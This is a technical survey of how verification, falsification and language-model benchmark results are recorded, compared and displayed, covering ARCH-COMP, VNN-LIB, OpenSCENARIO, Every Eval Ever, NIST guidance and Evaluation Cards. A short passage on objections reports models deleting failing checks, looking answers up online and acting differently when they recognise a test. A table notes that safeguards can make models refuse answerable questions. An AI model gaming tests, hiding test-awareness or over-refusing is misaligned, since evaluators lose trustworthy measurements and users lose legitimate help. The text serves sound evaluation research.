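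A team can make mistakes when converting values between the network and the plant. In TORA, a benchmark with a cart on a spring, the team must subtract 10 from one controller's output before passing it to the plant, and multiply the outputs of two others by 11. These steps appear in the prose, so a team can overlook them. *Closing the Loop* (2026) restates nine of the 2025 benchmarks in one mathematical form, with entries for the starting set, dynamics, controller, time step, horizon, and the sets to reach and avoid. The controller entry includes such conversions, but someone still had to add them by hand.

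Prose descriptions also contain errors of their own. The organisers' page for the 2020 benchmarks, verivital's *ARCH-COMP2020*, tells users to take the 2021 versions, which fixed some typos. The 2026 report still has several inconsistencies:

| Benchmark | Inconsistency |
|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | The text has the time to the encounter fall by one each second, but the equation adds one |
| CartPole | The formula for the pole's moment of inertia gives about 0.0101, but the listed value is 0.0105 |
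| Attitude control | The stated aim is to show that the requirement fails, but three tools proved that it holds |
| Attitude control, immrax | The results table records a violation, but the text reports a proof |

The tool developers evidently resolved some of these correctly. In CORA's plots for VerticalCAS, for example, time counts down to the encounter. But a newcomer who copied the equation would get a different problem, and a type checker would not detect the difference.

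Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard like VNN-LIB for these benchmarks, or a single file that also specifies the control period and how the controller connects to the plant. Related work shows that this is feasible. One paper in the workshop's proceedings, *ARCH26* (EasyChair, 2026), extends SpaceEx, a file format for hybrid systems, so that the model file also contains the requirement on the system's behaviour over time. The competition's category for linear systems already uses a standardised format to add secret benchmarks shortly before evaluation, so that teams cannot tune their tools for them.

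### Scenario languages for simulation

Nobody can write down the equations for a self-driving car in city traffic as they can for a pendulum, so developers test such systems in simulators and describe the test situations in scenario languages. The best-known standards are the two languages that ASAM, an industry body for automotive development and testing, publishes under the name OpenSCENARIO.

OpenSCENARIO XML, now at version 1.4.0, describes precise manoeuvres. A file contains a storyboard of events, each with a trigger and an action, such as "when the gap falls below 20 metres, the lead car brakes", and refers to a separate file for the road network. ASAM's *Introduction* lists what the standard leaves out, including the test verdict, detailed vehicle dynamics, models of driver behaviour, and how a simulator should interpret the weather. The car may therefore crash in one simulator but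 not in another, even when both run the same file correctly.

OpenSCENARIO DSL, at version 2.2.0, uses constraints to describe whole families of situations. In the competition's cruise control benchmark, for example, a lead car suddenly slows down. ASAM's *Terms and definitions* calls this description a functional scenario. Adding ranges, such as placing the lead car between 90 and 110 metres along the road, makes it a logical scenario. Choosing one value from each range gives a concrete scenario that a simulator can run. The DSL can express the ranges, and a tool can then generate the concrete scenarios.

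The language has no built-in way to make some values more likely than others, though ASAM's *Introduction* (2026) explains how to call an external function for this. Scenic, a language from the University of California, Berkeley, has probability distributions built in. A Scenic scenario is a short program with random choices, and each run produces a new scene. Developers need such distributions to estimate how often a system fails, but not if they only want to find a failure.

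The two OpenSCENARIO languages are incompatible, and ASAM does not directly support conversion between them, according to ASAM's *Backward compatibility*. A test report should therefore name the language and its version, not just "OpenSCENARIO".

### Reporting a search for failures

Falsification is a search for a starting state and input signal that make a simulated system violate its requirement. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to minimise robustness. The tool simulates the system on an input, computes the robustness, tries another input that may lower it, and stops when the value is negative.

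ARCH-COMP has a separate category for this, which had eight tools in 2026. According to *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), the teams ran ten trials per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per trial. They used their own machines and different versions of MATLAB and its simulator, Simulink. Khandait then checked the submitted inputs independently. None of these tools took part in the repeatability evaluation.

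The check exposed two problems with how teams record failures. In a fuel control benchmark, the throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. The tool ARIsTEO produced inputs just below this limit, but the exported CSV file rounded them to exactly 61.2, so the checker rejected them as invalid. Another tool, FalCAuN, samples signals only at certain times, so it can miss a moment between samples when the requirement was met. Some of the violations it reported were therefore not violations under the standard meaning of the formula.

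To let someone else replay a failure and judge the search, a falsification report needs these entries:

| Entry | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model and simulator version | Model file hash, Simulink release, time step of 0.01 seconds | A small numerical difference can turn a narrow violation into a pass |
| Starting state and input signal | Throttle and brake at each control point, unrounded | These values reproduce the failure |
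| Interpolation | Constant between control points | Joining the same points with a curve gives a different signal |
| Formula and sampling | □[0, 20] v < 120, checked every 0.01 seconds | The verdict can depend on the moments examined |
| Robustness | −0.8 | A different value on replay reveals a difference in set-up |
| Random seed | 42 | It repeats the search that led to the failure |
| Search budget | 10 trials of up to 1,500 simulations | Without it, "no failure found" means little |

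The competition's format requires the benchmark, the starting state, the input signal and the expected verdict, plus the robustness if available. Khandait and colleagues list no field for the simulator version or the seed. The seed matters less, because the input signal is enough to replay a failure. For some tools, the seed would not be enough to repeat the search. GLLMPro, new in 2026, uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to propose inputs, and the model can give different answers to the same prompt. Its users should keep the prompts, the answers and the exact model version.

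The tools' budgets also differ in ways that a single number doesn't show. CRLFal, a tool based on reinforcement learning, stopped after 100 simulations. One version of Ψ-TaLiRo shared its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model. ATheNA's team first studied each model and wrote hints for the search by hand, and the simulation count doesn't include that work.

### A proof and an unsuccessful search

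The requirement □[0, 20] v < 120 in the table above comes from a benchmark called AT1. It demands that a car's speed v stay below 120 for 20 seconds, whatever the driver does with the throttle and brake. With the competition's fixed input format, the tools had very different success in finding a violation:

| Method | Successful trials out of 10 | Average simulations in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
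| Random inputs | 0 | – |
| ARIsTEO | 0 | – |
| ATheNA | 0 | – |
| Ψ-TaLiRo (ConBO-LS) | 5 | 1,132 |
| ForeSee | 8 | 473 |
| CRLFal | 10 | 31 |
| GLLMPro | 10 | 1 |

If each random trial used its full budget, all 15,000 random inputs passed, which is good statistical evidence that fewer than about one random input in 5,000 violates the requirement. But GLLMPro found a violation on its first attempt in every trial, presumably because the prompt included the signal names and a language model can guess that full throttle makes a car go fast. Real drivers can also apply full throttle, so it is little reassurance that random inputs rarely cause the failure.

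Some tools report a probability when their search finds no violation. Part-X, a method within Ψ-TaLiRo, estimates the share of inputs that violate a requirement, with 95% confidence bounds. For one requirement on a line of five cars, both bounds were zero to the printed precision, although Part-X had found violations in all ten trials with the fixed input format. An estimate of zero can therefore mean that violations are too rare for the method to measure, rather than absent.

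A reachability proof has no such gap. The three proofs for the single pendulum cover every starting state in the box and every moment from 0.5 to 1 second. They apply only to the pendulum in the equations, which has no friction, a massless rod and perfect sensors, and they do not cover anything after the first second. For guarantees over longer periods, developers can combine a verified network property with a proof in a theorem prover, as in the Vehicle car example. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes how Vehicle exports the network's property to different theorem provers.

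Reachability tools can also fail to reach a verdict. CORA returned "unknown" for one double pendulum controller that CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both proved correct. For spacecraft docking, no tool has proved the requirement over the full range of starting speeds, and JuliaReach proved it only with that range halved. Outside the halved range, the evidence consists of simulations that found no violation, and a report should describe it that way.

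## Recording test and benchmark results when no proof is available

The falsification tools in the previous section all start from a formula that defines failure. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually have no such formula because nobody can write down exactly which texts count as good answers to, for example, a medical question. These models are also too large for current verifiers. LLaMA 65B, which Meta released in 2023, has about 470 times as many parameters as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. Agents, which are language models that can run programs or browse the web, are even harder to verify because their next input depends on software that nobody has described in equations.

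Evaluators therefore mostly test these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and report the share that the model gets right. That share depends on many choices besides the model.

### Why scores on the same benchmark differ

Published scores for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, include 63.7 and 48.8. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, attribute the gap to the harness, the software that puts the questions to the model and marks the answers. The higher score came from a harness called HELM and the lower one from lm-eval-harness. Harnesses can mark multiple-choice questions in several ways, such as comparing the text the model writes with the correct answer or taking the option to which the model gives the highest probability. If the correct answer is B, a model that writes "I think it's B" may be marked wrong by the first method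 and right by the second.

Several other causes appear in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by a group of government bodies:

| Cause | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A model may misunderstand instructions that suit another model |
| Sampling settings | A higher "temperature" makes answers more random, but they can vary even at zero, for instance because the provider processes requests in batches |
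| Reasoning effort | More reasoning before the answer usually raises the score and the cost |
| Provider | Two companies may run the same model with different limits on text length or different quantisation |
| Safeguards | The model may refuse questions that it could answer |

The number of attempts can matter more than any of these. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each task, independently on every attempt, and gets five attempts per task. Its average score is 40%. If a task counts as solved after one success in five, a rule known as pass@5, the score is 92%. If a task requires at least three successes, the score is 32%.

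For agents, the result also depends on the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. Batzner and colleagues list these results for two Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.1%, at a cost of $412 | 42.2%, at a cost of $169 |
| Claude Code | 42.2%, at a cost of $332 | 77.8%, at a cost of $87 |

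The newer model scores much higher with Claude Code but lower with CORE-Agent. A table listing only each model's name and one score could support either ranking.

### The Every Eval Ever schema

*Every Eval Ever* is a schema, a fixed list of fields with rules for filling them, together with a public repository of results in that form. Each record is a file in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and describes one evaluation run of one model. It has five blocks:

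| Block | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the result comes from, which harness produced it, when someone created the record | When the evaluation ran |
| Model | The model's identity | The provider, or the local software that ran the model |
| Generation settings | Nothing | Temperature, length limit, prompt template, tools and other settings |
| Results | Benchmark, data source, metric and score | Sample size and uncertainty |
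| Single test items | Nothing, since the whole file is optional | Questions, answers and scores, one line per item |

The **Source** block records whether the results come from a paper or leaderboard or from the contributor's own run. It also records whether the evaluator was the model's developer ("first_party"), an independent group ("third_party") or the contributor of the record ("self"). These values overlap, because a developer that submits its own run could choose either "first_party" or "self".

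**Model.** The name has the form developer/model, with a date if the developer uses one. Separate fields identify a remote provider or a local program and its version.

If a generation setting is unknown, the contributor leaves it out. If the contributor filled in a default value, such as a temperature of 1, a reader could not tell whether it was reported or guessed.

**Results.** Each score comes with a description of its metric, including whether lower values are better. A score of 0.31 is good for a measure of toxic language but poor for a coding test. The metric's name can be ambiguous. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text. The formula is e^(L/N), where L is the total prediction error and N is the length of the text. The same predictions from Llama-2-7B give a perplexity of 5.47 on one standard text if N counts tokens, the word fragments that models process,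 and 8.79 if N counts words.

A companion file can hold the question, the reference answer, the model's output and the score for each test item. For agents, it holds the whole exchange of messages, including tool calls. Each item's line can also include a hash of the question and reference answer, which helps match items that two sources number differently.

### A record for an invented evaluation

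Suppose a hospital tests Clarity 2, an invented model from an invented company called Acme, on DoseBench, an invented set of 500 questions about medication doses. The model answers 412 correctly. An abridged record, with some of the inner fields simplified, could look like this:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "dosebench/acme/clarity-2-2026-08-01/1791072000",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1791072000",
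  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "organization": "Example Hospital",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "example-harness", "version": "2.1.0"},
  "model_info": {
    "id": "acme/clarity-2-2026-08-01",
    "inference_platform": "acme"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "DoseBench",
    "source_data": {"source_type": "other", "dataset": "DoseBench 1.2"},
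    "metric_config": {"metric": "accuracy", "lower_is_better": false},
    "score_details": {
      "score": 0.824,
      "uncertainty": {
        "n_samples": 500,
        "standard_error": 0.017,
        "confidence_interval_95": [0.791, 0.857]
      }
    },
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": {
        "temperature": 0,
        "max_tokens": 2000,
        "prompt_template": "dose-prompt-3"
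      },
      "additional_details": {"attempts": 1, "tools": "none"}
    }
  }],
  "detailed_evaluation_results": {"path": "samples.jsonl", "rows": 500}
}
```

The long number is the time at which the hospital created the record, in seconds since the start of 1970. Most of the other fields make a particular comparison possible:

| Field | Comparison |
|---|---|
| `evaluator_relationship` | Acme's own scores against those of outsiders |
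| `eval_library` | Scores from the same harness, which avoids gaps like the one for LLaMA 65B |
| `id` and `inference_platform` | The August version against a later one, or the same version at two providers |
| `source_data` | Runs on the same edition of the questions |
| `metric_config` | Results with the same metric, in the right direction |
| `generation_config` | Runs that differ only in the prompt, the temperature or the number of attempts |
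| `uncertainty` | Two scores, with an idea of how much of the gap could be chance |
| `detailed_evaluation_results` | Two models question by question |

The standard error is √(0.824 × 0.176 / 500), or about 0.017. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of 82.4%, from 79.1% to 85.7%.

Suppose a rival model gets 425 of the same 500 questions right, or 85.0%. The gap is 2.6 percentage points, and the standard error of a difference between two such scores is about 2.3 points, so judging from the totals alone, the gap could easily be due to chance. The item files may provide clearer evidence. Suppose they show 27 questions that only one model got right, 20 by the rival and 7 by Clarity 2. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so this is fairly strong evidence that the rival is better.

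A confidence interval also needs a statement of what it covers. NIST AI 800-3, a publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). The interval above treats the 500 questions as a random sample, so it describes the wider population. For accuracy on these 500 alone, the uncertainty comes from how much the model's answers vary between runs, which one attempt per question cannot measure. NIST recommends a family of regression models that in many cases measure the uncertainty more precisely, and illustrates them with 22 language models on three benchmarks.

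### What the repository holds

Batzner and colleagues took their method from Croissant, a standard for describing datasets. They collected structured feedback from about 40 researchers and looser comments from about 110. A field entered the schema if at least one harness or publication already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected others to be able to report it in future.

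By May 2026, the repository held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The results had arrived in 31 formats. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning these evaluations would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for reading research papers, so most are published scores rather than new runs.

The count of models is probably too high. The list of most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" (610 runs) and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" (604 runs), in seventh and eighth place. If they are the same model, it belongs in second place, just ahead of GPT-4. The schema prescribes a form for names, but contributors evidently still write the same name in different ways.

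Converting the results also showed how little most sources report. These are the average shares of records that contain each field, with all 31 formats weighted equally:

| Field | Share filled |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source address | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Sample size | 30% |
| Provider | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Length limit | 23% |

The figures are worse when every result counts equally, with more than 98% of results having no known provider. The record for Clarity 2 is therefore much more complete than a typical one.

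A rerun of older evaluations shows what the item files can reveal. Batzner and colleagues repeated fourteen HELM benchmarks with three small language models and compared each answer's score with the official one:

- On a benchmark about matching product listings, the comparison was impossible. A change in the order of the data had made the same HELM recipe select different examples.
- On a reasoning benchmark, the official answers of one model, Pythia, were all empty and had scored zero. The local run produced real answers with low scores.
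- On a benchmark of factual questions, about 92% of the scores agreed, which random sampling can explain.

Someone who saw only the average scores could have mistaken the empty answers for poor reasoning. The problem was visible in the item files, but Batzner and colleagues caution that readers cannot always identify the cause from such records when details of how the model ran are missing.

The repository never overwrites a record. Contributors correct an error by adding a new record that points to the old one, and they mark a faulty record as retracted without deleting it, so earlier analyses remain reproducible. Both LLaMA scores are valid records under these rules. The maintainers do not decide which of two methodologically sound runs is right.

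### The logs of test harnesses

A harness already writes its own log when it runs, and *Every Eval Ever* has programs that convert the logs of three common ones:

| Harness | What it saves | Single answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute | One file with the task, model, settings, software versions, solution steps, scores and times | Full traces, including tool calls |
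| HELM, from Stanford University | Several files per run, for the specification, the requests and the scores | Prompts and outputs in one file, scores in another |
| lm-eval-harness, from EleutherAI | One results file, which can cover many tasks | Only if the user turns on sample logging |

These logs usually contain more detail about a run than a shared record does. Inspect's logs are the most useful of the three for agents because they include the available tools, the limits on the run and the settings of the sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent works). But each log format covers only runs of its own harness, while the shared schema can also hold a score from a paper. Evaluators should keep the original log along with the converted record.

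Checking the conversion also requires the original log. If an lm-eval-harness log has no numeric score for an item, the converter enters a score of 0 and marks the answer as wrong. An analyst with only the converted file cannot distinguish such an item from a real mistake. This is inconsistent with the schema's rule for generation settings, which keeps missing values missing.

### Official guidance on reporting

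NIST published the draft NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is voluntary and mainly addresses technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked for comments until 31 March, including on which practices are already established and which are only emerging. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on the reliability of agents. Average accuracy can hide differences in reliability, because an agent that always solves the same half of its tasks has the same average as one that solves every task half the time.

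The International Network's guide, published in July 2026, builds on NIST's draft. The Network's ten members include the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as its first of this kind. Its recommendations go well beyond the required fields of *Every Eval Ever*:

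| Information | *Every Eval Ever* | The Network's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test and the ability it measures | No main field | Define before testing and refer to it in the report |
| Model version and provider | Model required, provider optional | Record both |
| Prompts and settings | Optional | Record, including the settings that evaluators tried and dropped |
| Uncertainty | Optional | Report |
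| Full logs | Optional | Keep, including those of any model that marks the answers |
| Version of the evaluation code | Harness required, other details optional | Record the exact version |
| Safeguards | No main field | State whether they were on, and why |

Everything in the right-hand column is optional, and the guide calls for keeping full logs but not for publishing them. It also doesn't specify which items a small evaluator with little money should prioritize. By contrast, an *Every Eval Ever* record fails an automatic check if it lacks a required field.

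The Network warns against adjusting prompts and settings on the same questions that produce the final score, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. In its guide, it suggests tuning on 70–80% of the questions and keeping 20–30% for the final test, though it says the right split depends on the case. That would leave 100 to 150 of the 500 DoseBench questions for the final test. With 100 questions and the same accuracy, the confidence interval would extend about 7.5 percentage points in each direction instead of 3.3. The hospital could avoid this loss of precision by tuning on other questions of the same kind. Either way, the record should identify the questions the evaluators had seen before the final run, but the schema has no main field for that.

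The guide covers only automated tests with existing benchmarks. It refers readers elsewhere for agents and for studies of uplift, which measure how much an AI system helps people with a task. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on such studies, with comments open until 22 February.

### Objections to standard records

**A test recorded in a standard format can still be invalid.** *Measuring what Matters* (2025) urges benchmark designers to define the ability they want to measure, test only that ability, and justify the link between the ability and the test. DoseBench could fail this standard even if it were perfectly documented. If its questions give each patient's weight in a badly formatted table, a low score may reflect trouble reading the table rather than working out doses. A model that scores high may also not do as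 well on real wards. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research calls it "very difficult" to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting.

Supporters can answer that item files and transcripts give critics what they need to examine a test. Models sometimes find the answers online or delete the checks that their code fails, which a transcript can reveal but a score cannot. But transcripts don't show every problem. A model may behave differently because it recognises a test, and the Network warns that the model may not mention this. The objection is correct, and the records help only people who read them.

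**Fields are often left empty.** Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), whose *Evaluation Cards* reporting layer draws on the repository, found that 96.5% of results lack at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Batzner and colleagues deliberately accept partial records, because a strict standard would exclude most existing results and an empty field at least shows readers what is missing. This is a good defence for old scores, whose settings may be lost, but a weaker one for new runs, because the harness has the settings and a converter can copy them. A publisher or customer could reasonably require more fields for new results than the schema does.

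**Publishing test items can contaminate them.** Once questions and answers are online, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and later scores will then partly measure memorization. Evaluators can leave out the item file, but they then lose question-by-question comparisons. There is no obvious compromise within the schema, which requires every line of that file to include the input, even if a hash would be enough to match the items.

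Another solution is to let a trusted body hold the questions. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a scheme that NIST started in July 2026. Data owners submit test sets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on questions that developers never see. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI, a data company, also held back the data for DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that it built with NIST's AI centre. Secrecy protects the questions, but outsiders cannot check them for errors and have to trust whoever holds them.

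**Developers report selectively.** A developer can run many benchmarks and publish only the flattering results, and a repository cannot show results that nobody submitted. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developers' reports contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them.

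The source block helps here because readers can filter out developers' own scores or look for independent ones. But it does not create independent tests, and outside evaluators depend on developers for access. NPR reports that six AI companies pledged in September 2026 to work with independent evaluators, but that evaluators still have no uniform rules and much less power than the companies they assess. Preregistration would address the problem more directly. Evaluators would commit to their benchmarks and analysis before they receive the model, so readers could compare the published results with the plan and see which results are missing.

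## Showing results to developers and assessors

Software can read an evaluation record or a results file, but people usually want a plot, a table or a picture. The most helpful one depends on their question.

### What did the verifier check?

A verdict means little to someone who has not seen the property, and few people outside the field can read a VNN-LIB query. CoCoNet, the graphical tool that Demarchi and colleagues presented together with VNN-LIB, draws a network as a row of blocks, one per layer, between an input block and an output block. It shows each property as another block attached to the input or the output. For the cruise controller described earlier, the user selects the speed variable and enters the limits 0 and 50 in a form. The user must type any conditions the form does not support as formulas.

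CoCoNet can open ONNX and PyTorch models and save the network and the property as a pair of files. It can also check from the command line whether a model uses only the operations that VNN-LIB 1.0 covers. It helps people review the verification problem, but it does not run a verifier or display verdicts. The 2023 version handled only networks whose layers form a single chain.

### Which tool solves more?

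Papers and competitions usually answer this with a cactus plot, also called a quantile plot. Suppose tool A solves five of eight instances within the limit of 100 seconds, in 40, 1, 90, 3 and 8 seconds. To draw its curve, sort the times and plot the shortest above 1, the next above 2, and so on. Tool B solves four instances:

| Instances solved | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, seconds | 1 | 3 | 8 | 40 | 90 |
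| Tool B, seconds | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | – |

A curve that extends further to the right means more solved instances, and a lower curve means shorter times. The number of points below a given time on the vertical axis is the number of instances the tool solves within that limit. With 10 seconds per instance, A solves three and B solves four. With 100 seconds, A solves five and B still solves four. Some plots show the running total of the times instead, which would put A's last point at 142 seconds. Readers can check the axis label to see which is plotted.

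The plot does not show which instances each tool solved. B may have solved three that A could not, so that together they solve all eight, or it may have solved only instances that A also solved. The plot also does not show whether a tool timed out, crashed or returned "unknown" on the instances it failed to solve, because the curve ends at the last solved one. A user can expect more time to help only with the timeouts.

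An ordinary cactus plot also leaves out wrong answers. SV-COMP, the competition for software verifiers, includes them by using score-based quantile plots. The horizontal axis shows points instead of instances, and each curve starts at the tool's total penalty. If A's five answers were correct proofs worth 2 points each, its curve would run from 0 to 10. One additional wrong proof would subtract 32 points, so the curve would run from −32 to −22.

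A plot of a tool's correct answers alone can hide a large number of wrong ones. According to the results page of SV-COMP (2026), the tool Infer, which had no active team that year, scored −8,012 on 764 tasks about loops, where the maximum was 1,319. A tool loses at most 32 points for a wrong answer, so Infer must have given more than 250 wrong answers.

The results page also lets readers go from a total to a single verdict. Each cell of the main table gives a tool's points in one category, with the processor time of its successful runs below. A dash means that the tool did not run in that category. Links lead to detailed tables, generated by the measurement program BenchExec, that give the verdicts and logs for individual tasks. Beyer and Strejček use a separate label, "correct-unconfirmed", for right answers whose required witness no validator confirmed. The results archive of SV-COMP (2026)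 includes file hashes that readers can use to check a file's contents or retrieve a witness. CHC-COMP (2026), a competition for a kind of logic solver, uses the same table system.

### Where does the property hold?

A developer whose network violates a property usually wants to know how much of the input set is affected. A region map divides the input set into cells and marks each one as proved, violated or unknown.

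The worked example has two inputs between 0 and 1 and returns the distance between them, so its map is a square. Take the limit of 0.8, divide the square into 25 cells, and compute bounds for each cell with interval arithmetic:

```
x2 from 0.8 to 1.0    ?  P  P  P  P
x2 from 0.6 to 0.8    P  P  P  P  P
x2 from 0.4 to 0.6    P  P  P  P  P
x2 from 0.2 to 0.4    P  P  P  P  P
x2 from 0.0 to 0.2    P  P  P  P  ?
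                      x1 rises from left to right
```

P means that the bounds prove y ≤ 0.8 for the whole cell. In the two cells marked with a question mark, the output lies between 0.6 and 1, so the bounds don't show whether the property holds. Running the network at the outer corner of either cell gives an output of 1, which is a violation. But colouring the whole cell red would be misleading, because only half of it, a triangle in the corner, violates the property.

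Splitting the undecided cells into four improves the map:

| Width of the smallest cells | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 2% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 3% | 2% |

Here "violated" means that every point in the cell violates the property except one corner, where the output is exactly 0.8. Each round halves the undecided area but never removes it, because some cells always lie across the boundary. A good map therefore uses different colours for a cell with a known counterexample and a cell for which the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample. More computing time will turn many cells of the second kind green or red, but a cell across the boundary can only be split again.

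### What can the system reach?

A plot of a reachable set shows the outputs or states a system can produce, with the limit they must not cross. Because verifiers usually overestimate this set, the plotted set can cross the limit even when the system never would.

The worked example illustrates this if we plot its two internal values, h1 and h2, against each other. At least one of them is always zero, so the exact reachable set is two line segments, from 0 to 1 along each axis. Interval arithmetic gives only the bounds 0 and 1 for each value, so its plot fills the whole square. The requirement y ≤ 1 means that h1 + h2 must not exceed 1, which cuts the square in half along a diagonal. Half of the square violates the requirement, but the network cannot reach any point in that half.

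Plotting simulated runs on top of the set helps readers judge such an overlap. In this example, every simulated point would fall on one of the axes, and the forbidden half would stay empty. That suggests the bounds are too loose, but it does not prove that the requirement holds. A simulated point beyond the limit would prove a violation, at least for the simulated system.

NNV, a verification tool from Vanderbilt University, can draw both exact and over-approximated sets. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool stores them as star sets, each made up of a centre, a list of directions, and linear constraints on how far one may move in each direction. When NNV computes exactly, the distances moved also link each output to the inputs behind it, so a developer can cut the output set at the limit and trace the forbidden part back to a set of counterexamples. For the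 limit of 0.8, this would give both triangles in the corners of the map, while a single counterexample such as (1, 0) would not show their size.

The sets that NNV estimates by conformal prediction need a clear label, because they look the same on a plot as proven sets but may leave out some outputs. Tumlin and colleagues tested this method on three properties of an object detector, with 9,230 sampled inputs for each. With 99.9% confidence over the random choice of samples, a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the set. NNV reported all three properties as "UNSAT", the same word it uses for a proof.

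### Why did it fail?

Developers can learn more from a counterexample when they see it next to a similar input that passes. Here are two inputs to the worked example, again with the limit at 0.8:

| | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Counterexample | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |

The comparison shows that the change in x1 caused the violation by changing h1. If the verifier had returned (0, 1) instead, both inputs and both internal values would differ, and the table would be less useful.

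The usual display for images puts the original on the left and the counterexample on the right. People can't see a change of 1/255 per pixel, so a third picture should show the difference, magnified perhaps a hundred times. Its caption must state the magnification, or readers may think the attack distorted the image heavily. *NeuralVis* (2019) presents a tool that also compares what the two images produce in each layer of the network.

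For a system that runs over time, the counterexample is a trace, which lists the states from the start to the violation. Raw traces are hard to read because they give the value of every variable at every step. Engineers at Bosch developed a tool that highlights the states and variables involved in the error and adds a sentence naming the faulty component and requirement. Ovsiannikova (2021) describes Oeritte, which shows counterexamples on the block diagrams that control engineers already use. One of its applications was a safety system for a nuclear power plant.

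None of these displays fully explains a network's decision. *VeriX* (2022) points out that neither a proof nor a counterexample shows why a network makes a particular prediction. It proposes using a verifier to find which parts of an input the prediction depends on.

### How far can a reader trust a benchmark score?

A score for a language model needs a different kind of display, because readers mainly want to know how the evaluators obtained it and whether they can compare it with other scores. Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues launched in June 2026, is a website that collects results from *Every Eval Ever* and adds information about each benchmark and model. Next to the scores it displays four signals:

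| Signal | What the reader sees | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the temperature and length limit are known, plus further settings for agents | Ignores random seeds and hardware |
| Completeness | The share of 28 documentation fields that are filled for the benchmark | Counts fields and does not judge the test |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and known risks of the benchmark | Relies on what the reporter states |
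| Comparability | A warning if scores differ by more than 5% between set-ups or organisations | Ignores differences due to chance |

The site also records exactly what each score measures. For a claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", it lists a particular set of 500 problems, a subset of advanced ones, and accuracy as the metric. Someone who compared this score with one on the whole of MATH would be comparing different tests.

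Readers can choose between two views of the same record. The summary view, which is the default, is for regulators and others without technical training. If the settings are missing, it displays the message "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also describes in plain language what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. The research view lists the missing fields by name and shows which settings differ between two conflicting scores.

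Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Besides the gaps described in the previous section, they found that:

- 95.6% of the results, counted once per model and metric, had no length limit and 93.9% had no temperature;
- no result for an agent included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run;
- the median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled;
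- only the developer had reported a result for 15.1% of agent benchmark entries, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

The site held 213 GPT-5 results from 19 organisations, and only 11 of them included both basic settings. The model's scores on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, depending on who reported them.

The missing settings are a serious problem, but some of the other figures may reflect gaps in the website as much as gaps in the field's reporting. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have an automatically generated description in the system. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with such a description had 93% of their fields filled, and the others had 11%. The low median therefore mostly reflects missing descriptions, and the information may exist in the benchmark's own paper.

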